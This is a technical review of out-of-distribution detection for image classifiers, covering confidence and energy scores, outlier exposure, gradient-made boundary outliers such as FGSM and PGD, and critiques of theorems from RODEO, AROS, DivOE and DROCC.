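# Training out-of-distribution detectors on adversarial examples near the in-distribution boundary

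## Why inputs that resemble the training data are hard to detect

An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes and assigns one of them to every image, including images of things not on the list. Out-of-distribution detection means spotting those images so that the system can withhold its prediction or pass the case to a person. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave the example of medical diagnosis, where if a model confidently misdiagnoses a case it should have flagged, nobody has a reason to check the result.

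An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that supplied the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another distribution, usually one whose classes the model never learned. In a standard test, researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as automobile, truck, cat and dog, and then show it images from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes. Both collections consist of 32×32-pixel colour photographs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) points out that the two still have a good deal in common. For example, CIFAR-10 has trucks and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks. A good detector should reject a pickup truck as OOD, but the classifier will probably label it "truck" because it has only ten labels available.

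CIFAR-100 is therefore near-OOD for this classifier, meaning that it resembles the ID data in content and style. Far-OOD inputs do not; the usual example is SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, take the distinction from the OpenOOD benchmark, where near-OOD data differ from the ID data mainly in meaning, while far-OOD data also differ in how the images look. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a cut-down version of the ImageNet photo collection), and the far sets are SVHN, handwritten digits, textures and scenes. The labels are rough because they apply to whole datasets. A pickup truck is surely nearer to CIFAR-10 than a clock is, though both belong to CIFAR-100.

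### Scoring an input

A detector reduces each input to a single number, the OOD score, and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score uses what the classifier already produces. For an input $x$ the network computes one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}, \qquad \text{MSP}(x) = \max_i p_i(x).$$

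A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) counts as evidence that the input is OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score as a baseline but warned that it is a poor measure of confidence. The exponential in the softmax grows so fast that a logit only slightly larger than the others can receive nearly all the probability. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score is still useful because confidence tends to be even higher on ID images.

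Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with the energy,

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)},$$

which is low for inputs that resemble the training data and high for others. They compare a CIFAR-10 image with a house number from SVHN. The softmax scores are 1.0 and 0.99, almost useless for telling them apart, while the energies are −11.19 and −7.11. The reason is a short piece of algebra. Taking the logarithm of the MSP gives $\log \text{MSP}(x) = E(x) + \max_i f_i(x)$. On ID inputs the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so the two terms partly cancel in the sum, and the softmax score loses information that the energy keeps.

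FPR95 and AUROC measure how well a detector's score separates in-distribution (ID) images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. FPR95 is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. For example, if a detector accepts 19 of 20 CIFAR-10 images (ID) and 6 of 10 CIFAR-100 images (OOD), its FPR95 is 60%. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the share of all possible ID-OOD pairs in which the OOD image has the more outlying score. The images in this example form 200 pairs, so if the CIFAR-100 image has the more outlying score in 176 of them, the AUROC is 88%, compared with 50% for chance.

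The invented numbers are not far from real ones. One detector that Stoica and colleagues tested on this same pair of datasets, which takes the median score over noisy copies of an image, had an AUROC of 82.95% and an FPR95 of 61.67%. An AUROC in the eighties sounds respectable, and yet most of the CIFAR-100 images got through. (Papers also disagree about FPR95. Hendrycks and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, turn it round and count false alarms on ID images when the detector catches 95% of outliers, so their figures are not comparable with the others here.)

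### What nearness does to the scores

In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested an extreme case. They randomly split CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 for testing, so that ID and OOD images came from one collection and differed only in class. A DenseNet (a common type of image network) using the MSP score accepted 84.1% of the images from the 20 unseen classes at the 95% threshold. They also found that detection tended to get worse as the statistical distance between training and test collections shrank.

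The same is true of text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, then tried to detect words from other sources. The AUROC was 80% for words from Twitter but 61% for words from weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose. The model's average confidence on the weblog words was 93%.

A network trained on CIFAR-10 learns whatever features separate trucks from the nine other classes, such as wheels, a cab and a load bed. A pickup truck from CIFAR-100 has all of these. They raise the "truck" logit, which raises the MSP and lowers the energy, so a better formula for the score cannot help much. Liu and colleagues' energy score, with no retraining, reached an AUROC of 87% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, about what others report for plain MSP. If nothing in training has required the network to distinguish pickup trucks from other trucks, the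 remedy has to be a change in training.

### Outlier exposure and where it falls short

Outlier exposure (OE), the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, supplies such a reason. During training the classifier sees ID images with their labels and, alongside them, images from an auxiliary set of outliers. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(x')\Big].$$

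The left-hand term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct class $y$ a higher probability. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output, and it is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly. With ten classes, this term is 4.15 for an outlier that gets 0.91 for "truck" and 0.01 for each other class, and it falls to its minimum of 2.30 when every class gets 0.1. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images.

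Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers for the CIFAR classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. Fine-tuning with these outliers for ten epochs raised the average AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 89.3% to 97.8%.

Liu and colleagues built a version on energy. In place of the uniform target, it penalises ID images whose energy lies above a margin $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers whose energy lies below a margin $m_{\text{out}}$:

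$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big].$$

For CIFAR-10, the best energy margins were −23 and −5, which leave a wide gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Across six test sets, which did not include CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 33.01% for the energy score without fine-tuning, 8.53% with Outlier Exposure (OE) and 3.32% with the energy margins.

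These averages flatter both methods, because they consist largely or wholly of far-OOD data. Of the eight test sets behind the 97.8% figure, CIFAR-100 is the only near one. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reran the MSP detector with and without OE and reported each test set separately. Their AUROC figures, in per cent:

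| Classifier trained on | OOD test set | Without OE | With OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 87.77 | 93.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, resized (near) | 88.30 | 97.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 91.94 | 98.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 75.12 | 75.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized (near) | 74.56 | 76.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 71.43 | 86.86 |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, OE improves detection on every OOD dataset, though it removes only about half of the wrongly ordered pairs for CIFAR-100, compared with four fifths for SVHN. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the classifier had more trouble with SVHN than with CIFAR-10 before OE. OE fixed the problem with SVHN, which is far from the training data, but improved detection of CIFAR-10, which is close to it, by only 0.29 points.

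Salehi and colleagues concluded that OE methods were the only ones good at both near and far detection. The upper half of the table supports that conclusion, but the lower half does not. A third case, from the original OE paper, also counts against it. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, OE raised the AUROC only from 61.5% to 63.1% when the test images showed 69 other kinds of scene, but from 63.0% to 86.5% when they were ImageNet photographs.

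The number of classes is probably part of the problem. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier got 24% of its own test images wrong, against 5% for CIFAR-10, so low confidence is common on ID images too and is weaker evidence that an input is OOD. Salehi and colleagues cite a related result on ImageNet, where the average FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.34% to 76.94% as the number of ID classes grew from 50 to 1,000. But the number of classes cannot be the only cause, since the same classifier improved by 15 points on SVHN. The other likely cause is that the outliers are photographs picked at random from the web, which seldom lie just outside the training classes, so the penalty seldom applies there. The figures are from 2021, and CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is still a standard near-OOD test in 2026.

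### Making outliers with gradients

If a random collection contains few outliers close to the ID data, one can try to make them using adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that move a model's output in a chosen direction. Training normally uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. To compute an adversarial perturbation, one holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss.

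Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the classification loss. Every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, unless its gradient is exactly zero. Computing the change takes one backward pass through the network. In the best-known demonstration, a change too small to see switched a network's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon". In another test, a network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images with an average confidence of 97.6%.

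To steer the model towards a particular wrong class $t$, an attacker subtracts the gradient of $L(\theta, x, t)$ instead. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents this as one step towards finding the image with the lowest loss for label $t$ among all images whose pixels differ from the original by at most $\varepsilon$.

One step is a crude way to solve that problem, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

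$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\big)\Big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The operation $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. With pixel values between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, no pixel can end more than 0.03 from where it started, however many steps there are. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early form of this iteration and reports that it produced better results than the single step. Twenty steps need about twenty times as much gradient computation as one, which matters when every training batch needs fresh examples.

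In either formula, $L$ can be any quantity with a gradient, including an OOD score, instead of the classification loss. Stoica and colleagues formulate attacks on a detector in both directions. Within the size limit, an attacker can search for the change that makes an ID image look most like an outlier, or the one that makes an outlier look most like ID data.

### Class boundary and ID boundary

The choice of $L$ matters because a classifier with a detector has two kinds of boundary, and papers often call either one the "decision boundary". The class boundary between cats and dogs is the surface where the "cat" and "dog" logits are equal and larger than all the others. The ID boundary is the surface where the OOD score equals the threshold, and it separates the inputs the detector accepts, whatever their class, from those it rejects.

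An input can be close to a class boundary and far from the boundary between ID and OOD data, or the reverse. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog is still ID, even though it lies on a class boundary. The pickup truck is OOD but may lie far from every class boundary, deep inside the "truck" region. An FGSM step that raises the classification loss on a cat image is meant to push the image across a class boundary. If the network then outputs "dog" with 97% confidence, a detector that relies on confidence may score the altered image as more typical of the ID data than the original.

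The two boundaries are also related, since most scores come from the same logits. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and gives an image logits of 10 for "cat" and "dog" and 0 for the rest. The MSP is 0.5, low enough for many thresholds to reject the image. The energy is about −10.7, slightly lower (more ID-like) than if "cat" alone had a logit of 10. In this case, the MSP makes an ambiguous image look unfamiliar, and the energy does not. Some detectors use distance to the class boundaries as their score because OOD inputs tend to lie closer to them than ID inputs do, but inputs like the pickup truck are exceptions.

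### Perturbing at test time

Gradients with respect to the input also appear in a method that involves no training. Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, leaves a finished network alone and perturbs each test image before scoring it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\big),$$

where $S(x; T)$ is the MSP after dividing all logits by a temperature $T$, often 1,000. The step has the same form as FGSM with the opposite purpose, since it makes the network more confident in the class it already prefers. For a small $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the score rises by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. This sum tends to be larger for ID images, so their scores rise more, and the gap widens.

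ODIN's gain is large for far-OOD data and small for near-OOD data. In the experiment with 80 training classes, it cut the DenseNet's FPR95 from 72.9% to 22.7% on crops from Tiny ImageNet, which are statistically farther from CIFAR than whole resized images. On the 20 unseen CIFAR classes, it cut the FPR95 from 84.1% to 81.1%. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ for each OOD dataset using 1,000 of its own images, so these figures, if anything, favour ODIN. The method also adds a forward and a backward pass for every input at inference.

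Training on perturbed examples changes the model's weights and leaves test images as they are, so the extra computation happens during training. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier contrast their method with ODIN on this point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*. ODIN perturbs test images, while their method perturbs outliers during training and then applies the outlier exposure (OE) loss to them.

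### Three choices

These methods differ in where the perturbation starts, what it optimises and what label the result gets. It can start from an ID training image, from the network's features for such an image, or from a known outlier. It can maximise the classification loss, which moves the example towards a class boundary, or the OOD score, which moves an ID image away from the ID data. For a known outlier, the natural aim is to bring the OOD score as close as possible to that of ID data.

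When PGD alters a CIFAR-10 cat until its energy is high, the effect of training on the altered image depends on its label. If the label stays "cat", this is ordinary adversarial training, and the network learns to accept a wider range of images around each cat. If the same image instead gets the uniform target of outlier exposure, it becomes a boundary outlier, and the detector learns to accept a smaller region.

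## What training outliers near the boundary can and cannot teach

How far training on boundary outliers should shrink the region a detector accepts depends on where the test outliers lie, which is unknown during training. Even a model with one number per input shows most of what can go wrong.

Suppose a network reduces every image to a single number $x$. ID images follow $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and test outliers follow $N(3,1)$. The detector trains on ID data and outliers from $N(m,1)$, then rejects any input above $m/2$. This threshold, halfway between the two training means, gives the fewest training errors when both groups are equally large.

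| Mean of training outliers | Threshold | Test outliers missed | False alarms on ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 84% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 31% |

With training outliers at a distance of 8, the detector makes almost no mistakes in training but then accepts most test outliers. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem with a toy example in which easy outliers leave a loose boundary and outliers close to the ID data tighten it. Training outliers can also be too close. At a distance of 1, they overlap the ID data so heavily that the detector misclassifies 31% of each group even in training. The sum of misses and false alarms is lowest at 3, where the training outliers match the test outliers.

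All three detectors have the same AUROC because each ranks inputs by $x$. A random test outlier has a larger $x$ than a random ID input with probability $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2})$, or 98.3%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The detectors also have the same FPR95, since the threshold for that metric is 1.645 for all three and 8.8% of the test outliers lie below it. Changing one number after training could turn the worst detector in the table into the best, without any new outliers.

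The likelihood ratio explains why. It is the density of the outliers at $x$ divided by the density of the ID data. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more outliers at any given rate of false alarms. AUROC depends only on how a score trades these two rates, so the likelihood ratio maximises it too, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets out. The difficulty, according to *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022), is that the density of the outliers is hard to obtain. Training outliers stand in for it. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that several common methods, if trained perfectly, amount to telling the ID data from the training outliers. In the example, the ratio is

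$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = e^{\,mx - m^2/2}.$$

The ratio rises with $x$ for every positive $m$. Moving the outliers along the line changes the threshold $m/2$, where the ratio passes 1, but doesn't change the order of the inputs.

### Outliers on the other side

If the test outliers are at −3 instead, the detector trained with outliers at 3 misses all but about three in a million, because it rejects only inputs above 1.5. Its AUROC is 1.7%, far below chance, and no threshold on $x$ can fix this, because nearly every outlier scores lower than nearly every ID input.

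If half the training outliers lie at 3 and half at −3, the likelihood ratio becomes $e^{-9/2}\cosh(3x)$, which grows equally in both directions from 0. It passes 1 at about ±1.73. The detector now raises false alarms on 8.3% of ID inputs and misses 10.2% of the test outliers, whichever side they are on.

In effect the score has changed from $x$ to $|x|$, which raises the AUROC for outliers at −3 from 1.7% to 96.7%. The second figure is the probability that an outlier $y$ lies farther from zero than an ID input $z$, which happens exactly when $y-z$ and $y+z$ have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each has the sign of the outlier's mean with probability 98.3%, so their signs agree with probability $0.983^2 + 0.017^2 \approx 0.967$.

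Detection gets worse on the side that was already covered. For outliers at 3, AUROC falls from 98.3% to 96.7% and FPR95 rises from 8.8% to 14.9%, because the detector has to spread its false alarms over both tails. Still, $|x|$ is a sensible score when nothing is known about where outliers will appear. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that ranking inputs by their ID density maximises AUROC when outliers are spread uniformly, and the density of $N(0,1)$ depends only on $|x|$.

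### How nearness can change the ranking

When each image is described by more than one number, nearer outliers can also improve the ranking if they lie in a different direction from the ID centre. In a two-coordinate example, the first coordinate represents an image's style and the second its content. ID data centre on $(0,0)$, with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and near-OOD test images centre on $(0,3)$, so they share the ID data's style but differ in content. If the training outliers centre on $(8,3)$, the score that best separates the training data is $8x_1 + 3x_2$, which depends mostly on style, and the AUROC on the test images is 77%. Moving the training outliers to $(2,3)$ raises the AUROC to 96%. Moving them to $(4, 1.5)$ also brings them much nearer, but the AUROC stays at 77% because their direction from the ID centre is unchanged.

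Something like this probably happens in deep networks. A network can reject an image of a house number by its style alone, but to reject a pickup truck, it has to use content. The network also learns its features during training, so a hard outlier may lead it to represent a detail it previously ignored. This can't happen in the toy model because its coordinates are fixed.

*POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) provides some evidence that the choice of outliers changes the ranking in practice. Its method selects the 50,000 images that appear closest to the ID boundary from a pool of 400,000 small ImageNet images. For a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with the same energy loss, using selected rather than random outliers raised the average AUROC from 96.68% to 97.79% and cut FPR95 from 19.25% to 15.14%. Three times as many random outliers still gave an FPR95 of 19.19%. Shifting the threshold cannot produce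 these gains. However, the six test sets were all far-OOD, so the result is little evidence about near-OOD inputs such as pickup trucks.

### RODEO's theorem on nearness

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, give a formal argument for near outliers to support their method of generating them. Their Theorem 3.1 extends the one-dimensional example to any number of dimensions and adds an attacker. ID data follow $N(0,I)$, test outliers $N(a,I)$ and training outliers $N(a',I)$, so every group has the same round shape. The angle between $a$ and $a'$ is $\theta$, and the attacker may move each test input by a distance of up to $\epsilon$. The best classifier for the training data measures how far an input lies in the direction of $a'$ and puts its threshold at $\|a'\|/2$. On the test data its error is

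$$\Big[1-\Phi\Big(\tfrac{\|a'\|}{2}-\epsilon\Big)\Big] + \Big[1-\Phi\Big(\|a\|\cos\theta-\tfrac{\|a'\|}{2}-\epsilon\Big)\Big].$$

The left bracket is the false-alarm rate and the right bracket is the miss rate. Their sum can exceed 1. For an equal mixture of ID data and outliers, the share of wrong decisions is half this sum. With no attacker, $\theta = 0$, $\|a\| = 3$ and $\|a'\| = 8$, the formula reproduces the first row of the table.

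By the theorem, if $\|a'\| \ge \|a\|$ and $\epsilon$ is small, the error grows as the training outliers move farther out at a fixed angle. The proof takes the derivative of the error with respect to $\|a'\|$. Moving the outliers outward reduces false alarms but increases misses, and misses rise faster than false alarms fall as long as $2\epsilon < \|a\|\cos\theta$. This condition means that the average outlier still scores higher than the average ID input after the attacker raises ID scores by $\epsilon$ and lowers outlier scores by $\epsilon$.

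Mirzaei and colleagues say that small attacks always meet the condition unless $\theta$ is exactly 90°. But the cosine has to be positive, so $\theta$ must be below 90°. With test outliers at −3 and training outliers on the positive side, the detector misses nearly all the test outliers. Moving the training outliers from 3 to 8 removes false alarms and lowers the summed error from 1.07 to 1.00, so placing them near the boundary does harm in this case.

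The assumption $\|a'\| \ge \|a\|$ also excludes training outliers that are nearer than the test outliers, like those at 1 in the table. The same derivative shows that the error is lowest at $\|a'\| = \|a\|\cos\theta$ and rises on both sides of it. The theorem therefore supports bringing distant outliers closer, but not as close as possible.

The theorem also assumes a fixed angle, which is a larger problem for using it to explain experiments. If only the length of $a'$ changes, only the threshold moves. With or without an attack, the AUROC is $\Phi\big((\|a\|\cos\theta - 2\epsilon)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, which does not depend on $\|a'\|$. RODEO's experiments report AUROC, so this theorem does not explain their improved results.

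### Theorems on variety

RODEO's Theorem 3.3 considers a detector's error when test outliers lie in the worst possible direction, at distance $\alpha$ from the centre of the in-distribution (ID) data. Mirzaei and colleagues assume that the spread $\sigma$ of each group is close to zero. If all training outliers come from a single Gaussian, the boundary is flat, and the worst test outliers lie on the opposite side of the ID data. The detector accepts all of these outliers, which make up half the test inputs, so its error is 50%. If the centres of the training outliers cover the whole sphere of radius $\alpha$, the best boundary is a sphere of radius $\alpha/2$, which encloses the ID data and excludes every possible test outlier, so the error is 0%.

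In one dimension, the "sphere" of radius 3 is the two points 3 and −3, so the two-sided example above is a case of this theorem with $\sigma = 1$. The assumption of zero spread removes that example's misses (about 10%) and false alarms (about 8%).

This assumption matters far more in high dimensions. After training on the full sphere, the best score is the distance from the centre. In 512 dimensions, a common size for the last feature layer of an image network, with $\sigma = 1$ and outliers at distance 3, this score gives an AUROC of about 58%, while a detector that used the right direction would reach 98.3%. Every coordinate adds random variation to the distance, but the outlier's shift appears in only one direction. Training on outliers that cover every direction equally therefore helps little. Variety should help more if it follows the directions in which real OOD images differ, which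 is a reason to take it from real images. Learned features do not form round Gaussian clouds, though, and the drop in AUROC can be much smaller in practice than this calculation suggests. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, replaced artificial outliers near the ID features with random noise in the feature space, and AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell only from 88.2% to 85.3%.

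Training on outliers in a single direction is a poor alternative when test outliers could lie in any direction. With zero spread and all outliers at the same distance, a detector trained on one direction catches only test outliers within 60° of it. This range covers a third of all directions in a plane, a quarter in three-dimensional space and almost none in 512 dimensions.

The theorem also supplies the correct radius. With zero spread, training outliers on a sphere of any radius below $2\alpha$ would still work, as long as they do not fall on the ID data. If the radius exceeds $2\alpha$, the boundary passes outside the test outliers, so the detector misses them all, however many directions the training outliers cover.

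In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) prove a result about the variety of training outliers without assuming Gaussian data. Among all the detectors that perform ideally on the training outliers, they consider the one with the highest error on the OOD inputs met in use. Adding outliers with new kinds of content can only remove detectors from this set, so the highest error cannot increase, and neither can the upper bound on error that they derive from it.

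The argument is so general that it offers little help in choosing which outliers to add. The bound might not fall at all, and the actual error can differ from the bound. The proof also requires every training outlier to be truly OOD. Methods that start from ID images risk breaking this requirement, for example by producing a perturbed cat image that still looks like an ordinary cat.

### The uniform example in the AROS paper

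Mirzaei and Mathis, whose method AROS creates artificial outliers in feature space, use the following example to show why it helps to train on outliers near the ID boundary. ID data are uniform between 0 and $a-\epsilon$, and test outliers are uniform between $a+\epsilon$ and $b$. The training outliers start at $a+r$, with $r \ge \epsilon$. An attacker can move any input by $\epsilon$.

Take $a = 10$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $b = 20$. The ID data end at 9 and the test outliers start at 11. A threshold $k$ that withstands the attack on the training data must lie between $a$ and $a+r-\epsilon$. If the training outliers start at 11, the only such threshold is 10, which makes no errors on the test data either. If they start at 14, any threshold from 10 to 13 does equally well in training. At 13, the detector accepts test outliers between 11 and 13 even without an attack, and the attacker can push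 those between 13 and 14 across. A third of the outliers get through, for an overall error of 16.7%. The paper's error formula simplifies to

$$\frac{k-a}{2(b-a-\epsilon)},$$

provided that $k+\epsilon$ does not exceed $b$. In the worst case the error therefore grows in proportion to $r-\epsilon$.

The qualification "in the worst case" matters because the threshold 10 is available at every $r$. A training procedure that always picked the lowest permitted threshold would therefore make no errors, however distant the outliers were. Nearby outliers help here by ruling out bad thresholds.

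The example also assumes an empty gap of width $2\epsilon$ between ID data and outliers, and the condition $r \ge \epsilon$ keeps training outliers out of both the gap and the ID data. These assumptions rule out any harm from training on outliers near the ID data. CIFAR-10 trucks and CIFAR-100 pickup trucks may not have such a gap between them. The example's outliers also lie on only one side of the ID data, and $x$ ranks them perfectly at every $r$, so this is again an argument about a threshold.

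An experiment in the same paper shows that detection can get worse when the training outliers are too close to the ID data. AROS fits Gaussians to the ID features, draws random points from them and keeps the unlikely ones as outliers. At a cutoff of $\beta = 0.1$, a point must be less likely than 90% of the ID training examples, and a higher $\beta$ allows more likely points. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AUROC was 88.2% at $\beta = 0.001$, 86.6% at 0.1, 79.4% at 0.25 and 65.4% at 0.5.

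The one-dimensional Gaussian example does not predict these losses in ranking, since its AUROC stayed the same when the outliers moved to 1. A likely reason for the losses is that AROS, at $\beta = 0.5$, draws its outliers from the same distribution as the less typical half of the ID data. The likelihood ratio is then constant over that region, so a perfectly trained detector gives a real outlier there the same score as an unusual ID image. If all test outliers fell in this region, such a detector would have an AUROC of 75%.

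### DivOE's theorem on the direction of the boundary

In *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduce DivOE, which perturbs known outliers to make them resemble ID data. In their Theorem 3.1, adapted from a result of Ming and colleagues, ID data follow $N(\mu,\sigma^2 I)$ and outliers follow $N(-\mu,\sigma^2 I)$. The detector accepts $x$ if $\theta^\top x$ is positive, where $\theta$ is now a vector of weights: the sum of the ID training examples minus the sum of the training outliers, all divided by the total number of examples. The boundary always passes through the origin, so training outliers can rotate it but not shift it. The theorem is therefore about the boundary's direction, whereas RODEO's theorem on nearness is about the threshold.

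Misses and false alarms are equally frequent here, and both rates equal $1-\Phi(q)$ with $q = \mu^\top\theta/(\sigma\|\theta\|)$. The theorem gives a lower limit for $q$ that holds with high probability:

$$q \;\ge\; \frac{\|\mu\|^2 - \sigma^{1/2}\|\mu\|^{3/2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2(\alpha-\tau)}{2\sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(d+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\big)+\|\mu\|^2}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of examples in each group. The term $\alpha-\tau$ limits how far the training outliers lie from the boundary on average, and $\tau$ grows with the size of the perturbation. A larger $\tau$ raises the limit on $q$, which lowers the upper bound on the error. The proof splits $\theta$ into $\mu$ and the deviations of the two group averages, then bounds each part. Keeping the outliers close to the boundary limits how much they can pull $\theta$ in the wrong direction.

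The theorem assumes that a perturbation brings outliers closer to the boundary. Zhu and colleagues support this assumption with plots, but add that it may fail if the original outliers are too far from the ID data or the perturbation is too weak. The gain under the theorem is also tiny. With $\sigma = 1$, $\|\mu\| = 10$ and unlimited data, reducing $\alpha-\tau$ from 1 to 0, the whole range that the proof covers, lowers the cap from 0.034% to 0.031%.

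The cap can also fall while the error rises. With $\sigma = 1$, $\|\mu\| = 3$, 512 dimensions and 50 examples in each group, the error is about 0.8% for ordinary outliers and about 4.9% for outliers that lie exactly on the boundary. Outliers on the boundary no longer indicate which side most outliers are on, so the difference between the group averages shrinks by half while the random noise in it stays the same. The theorem does not contradict this, because it compares only sets of outliers that are already near the boundary. Ordinary outliers in this example average about 18 on the scale where the proof allows at most 1.

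In this model, test outliers also have the same centre as the original training outliers, so the model cannot show what happens with unfamiliar outliers. Ming and colleagues sketch an extension to test outliers whose centre differs by up to a quarter of $\|\mu\|$, but they do not give a full proof.

Outliers near the boundary also seem to work badly alone in real networks. When Zhu and colleagues perturbed half of the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, FPR95 fell from 27.67% to 24.80%. When they perturbed all of them, it rose to 43.18%, much worse than with ordinary outlier exposure. The theorem does not predict this rise, because its cap keeps falling as the outliers approach the boundary. Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse result to reduced diversity among the outliers.

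## Pushing in-distribution inputs outwards

A set of ID images contains no outliers, but any image in it can be changed into one. If ID images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, a long enough step away from any of them should almost always end outside that part. In *DROCC*, Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) built a detector on this idea, using gradients to choose where each step ends.

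DROCC stands for deep robust one-class classification. In a one-class problem, all the training data belong to a single class, such as photographs of cats, and the detector has to reject everything else. A network trained only with the label "normal" can reach zero loss by giving that answer to every input. Deep SVDD, a 2018 method that trains a network to map normal inputs close to one point, has a similar weakness, because the network can map every input to that point. DROCC avoids the problem by generating examples labelled "not normal", which Goyal and colleagues call negatives.

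### How DROCC makes a negative

The network gives each input $x$ one number, $f_\theta(x)$, which training raises for normal inputs (label 1) and lowers for anomalous ones (label −1). DROCC begins with some ordinary training on the normal data alone. After that, it goes through these steps for every image $x$ in a batch:

1. Draw random noise $h$ from $N(0, I)$ and add it to the image.
2. Compute the loss for the label "anomalous", $\ell(f_\theta(x+h), -1)$, which is high if the network scores the noisy image as normal.
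3. Move $h$ a distance $\eta$ in the direction that raises this loss fastest: $h \leftarrow h + \eta\,\nabla_h \ell / \|\nabla_h \ell\|$.
4. Project $h$ onto the shell $r \le \|h\| \le \gamma r$, where $\gamma$ is usually 2. If $h$ is too short, stretch it to length $r$, and if it is too long, shrink it to $\gamma r$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the final $x+h$ as a negative.

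A gradient step on the network's weights then lowers

$$\lambda\|\theta\|^2 + \sum_{x}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), 1\big) + \mu\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+h), -1\big)\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ discourages large weights and $\mu$ sets how much the negatives count. The next batch gets new negatives, computed on the updated network.

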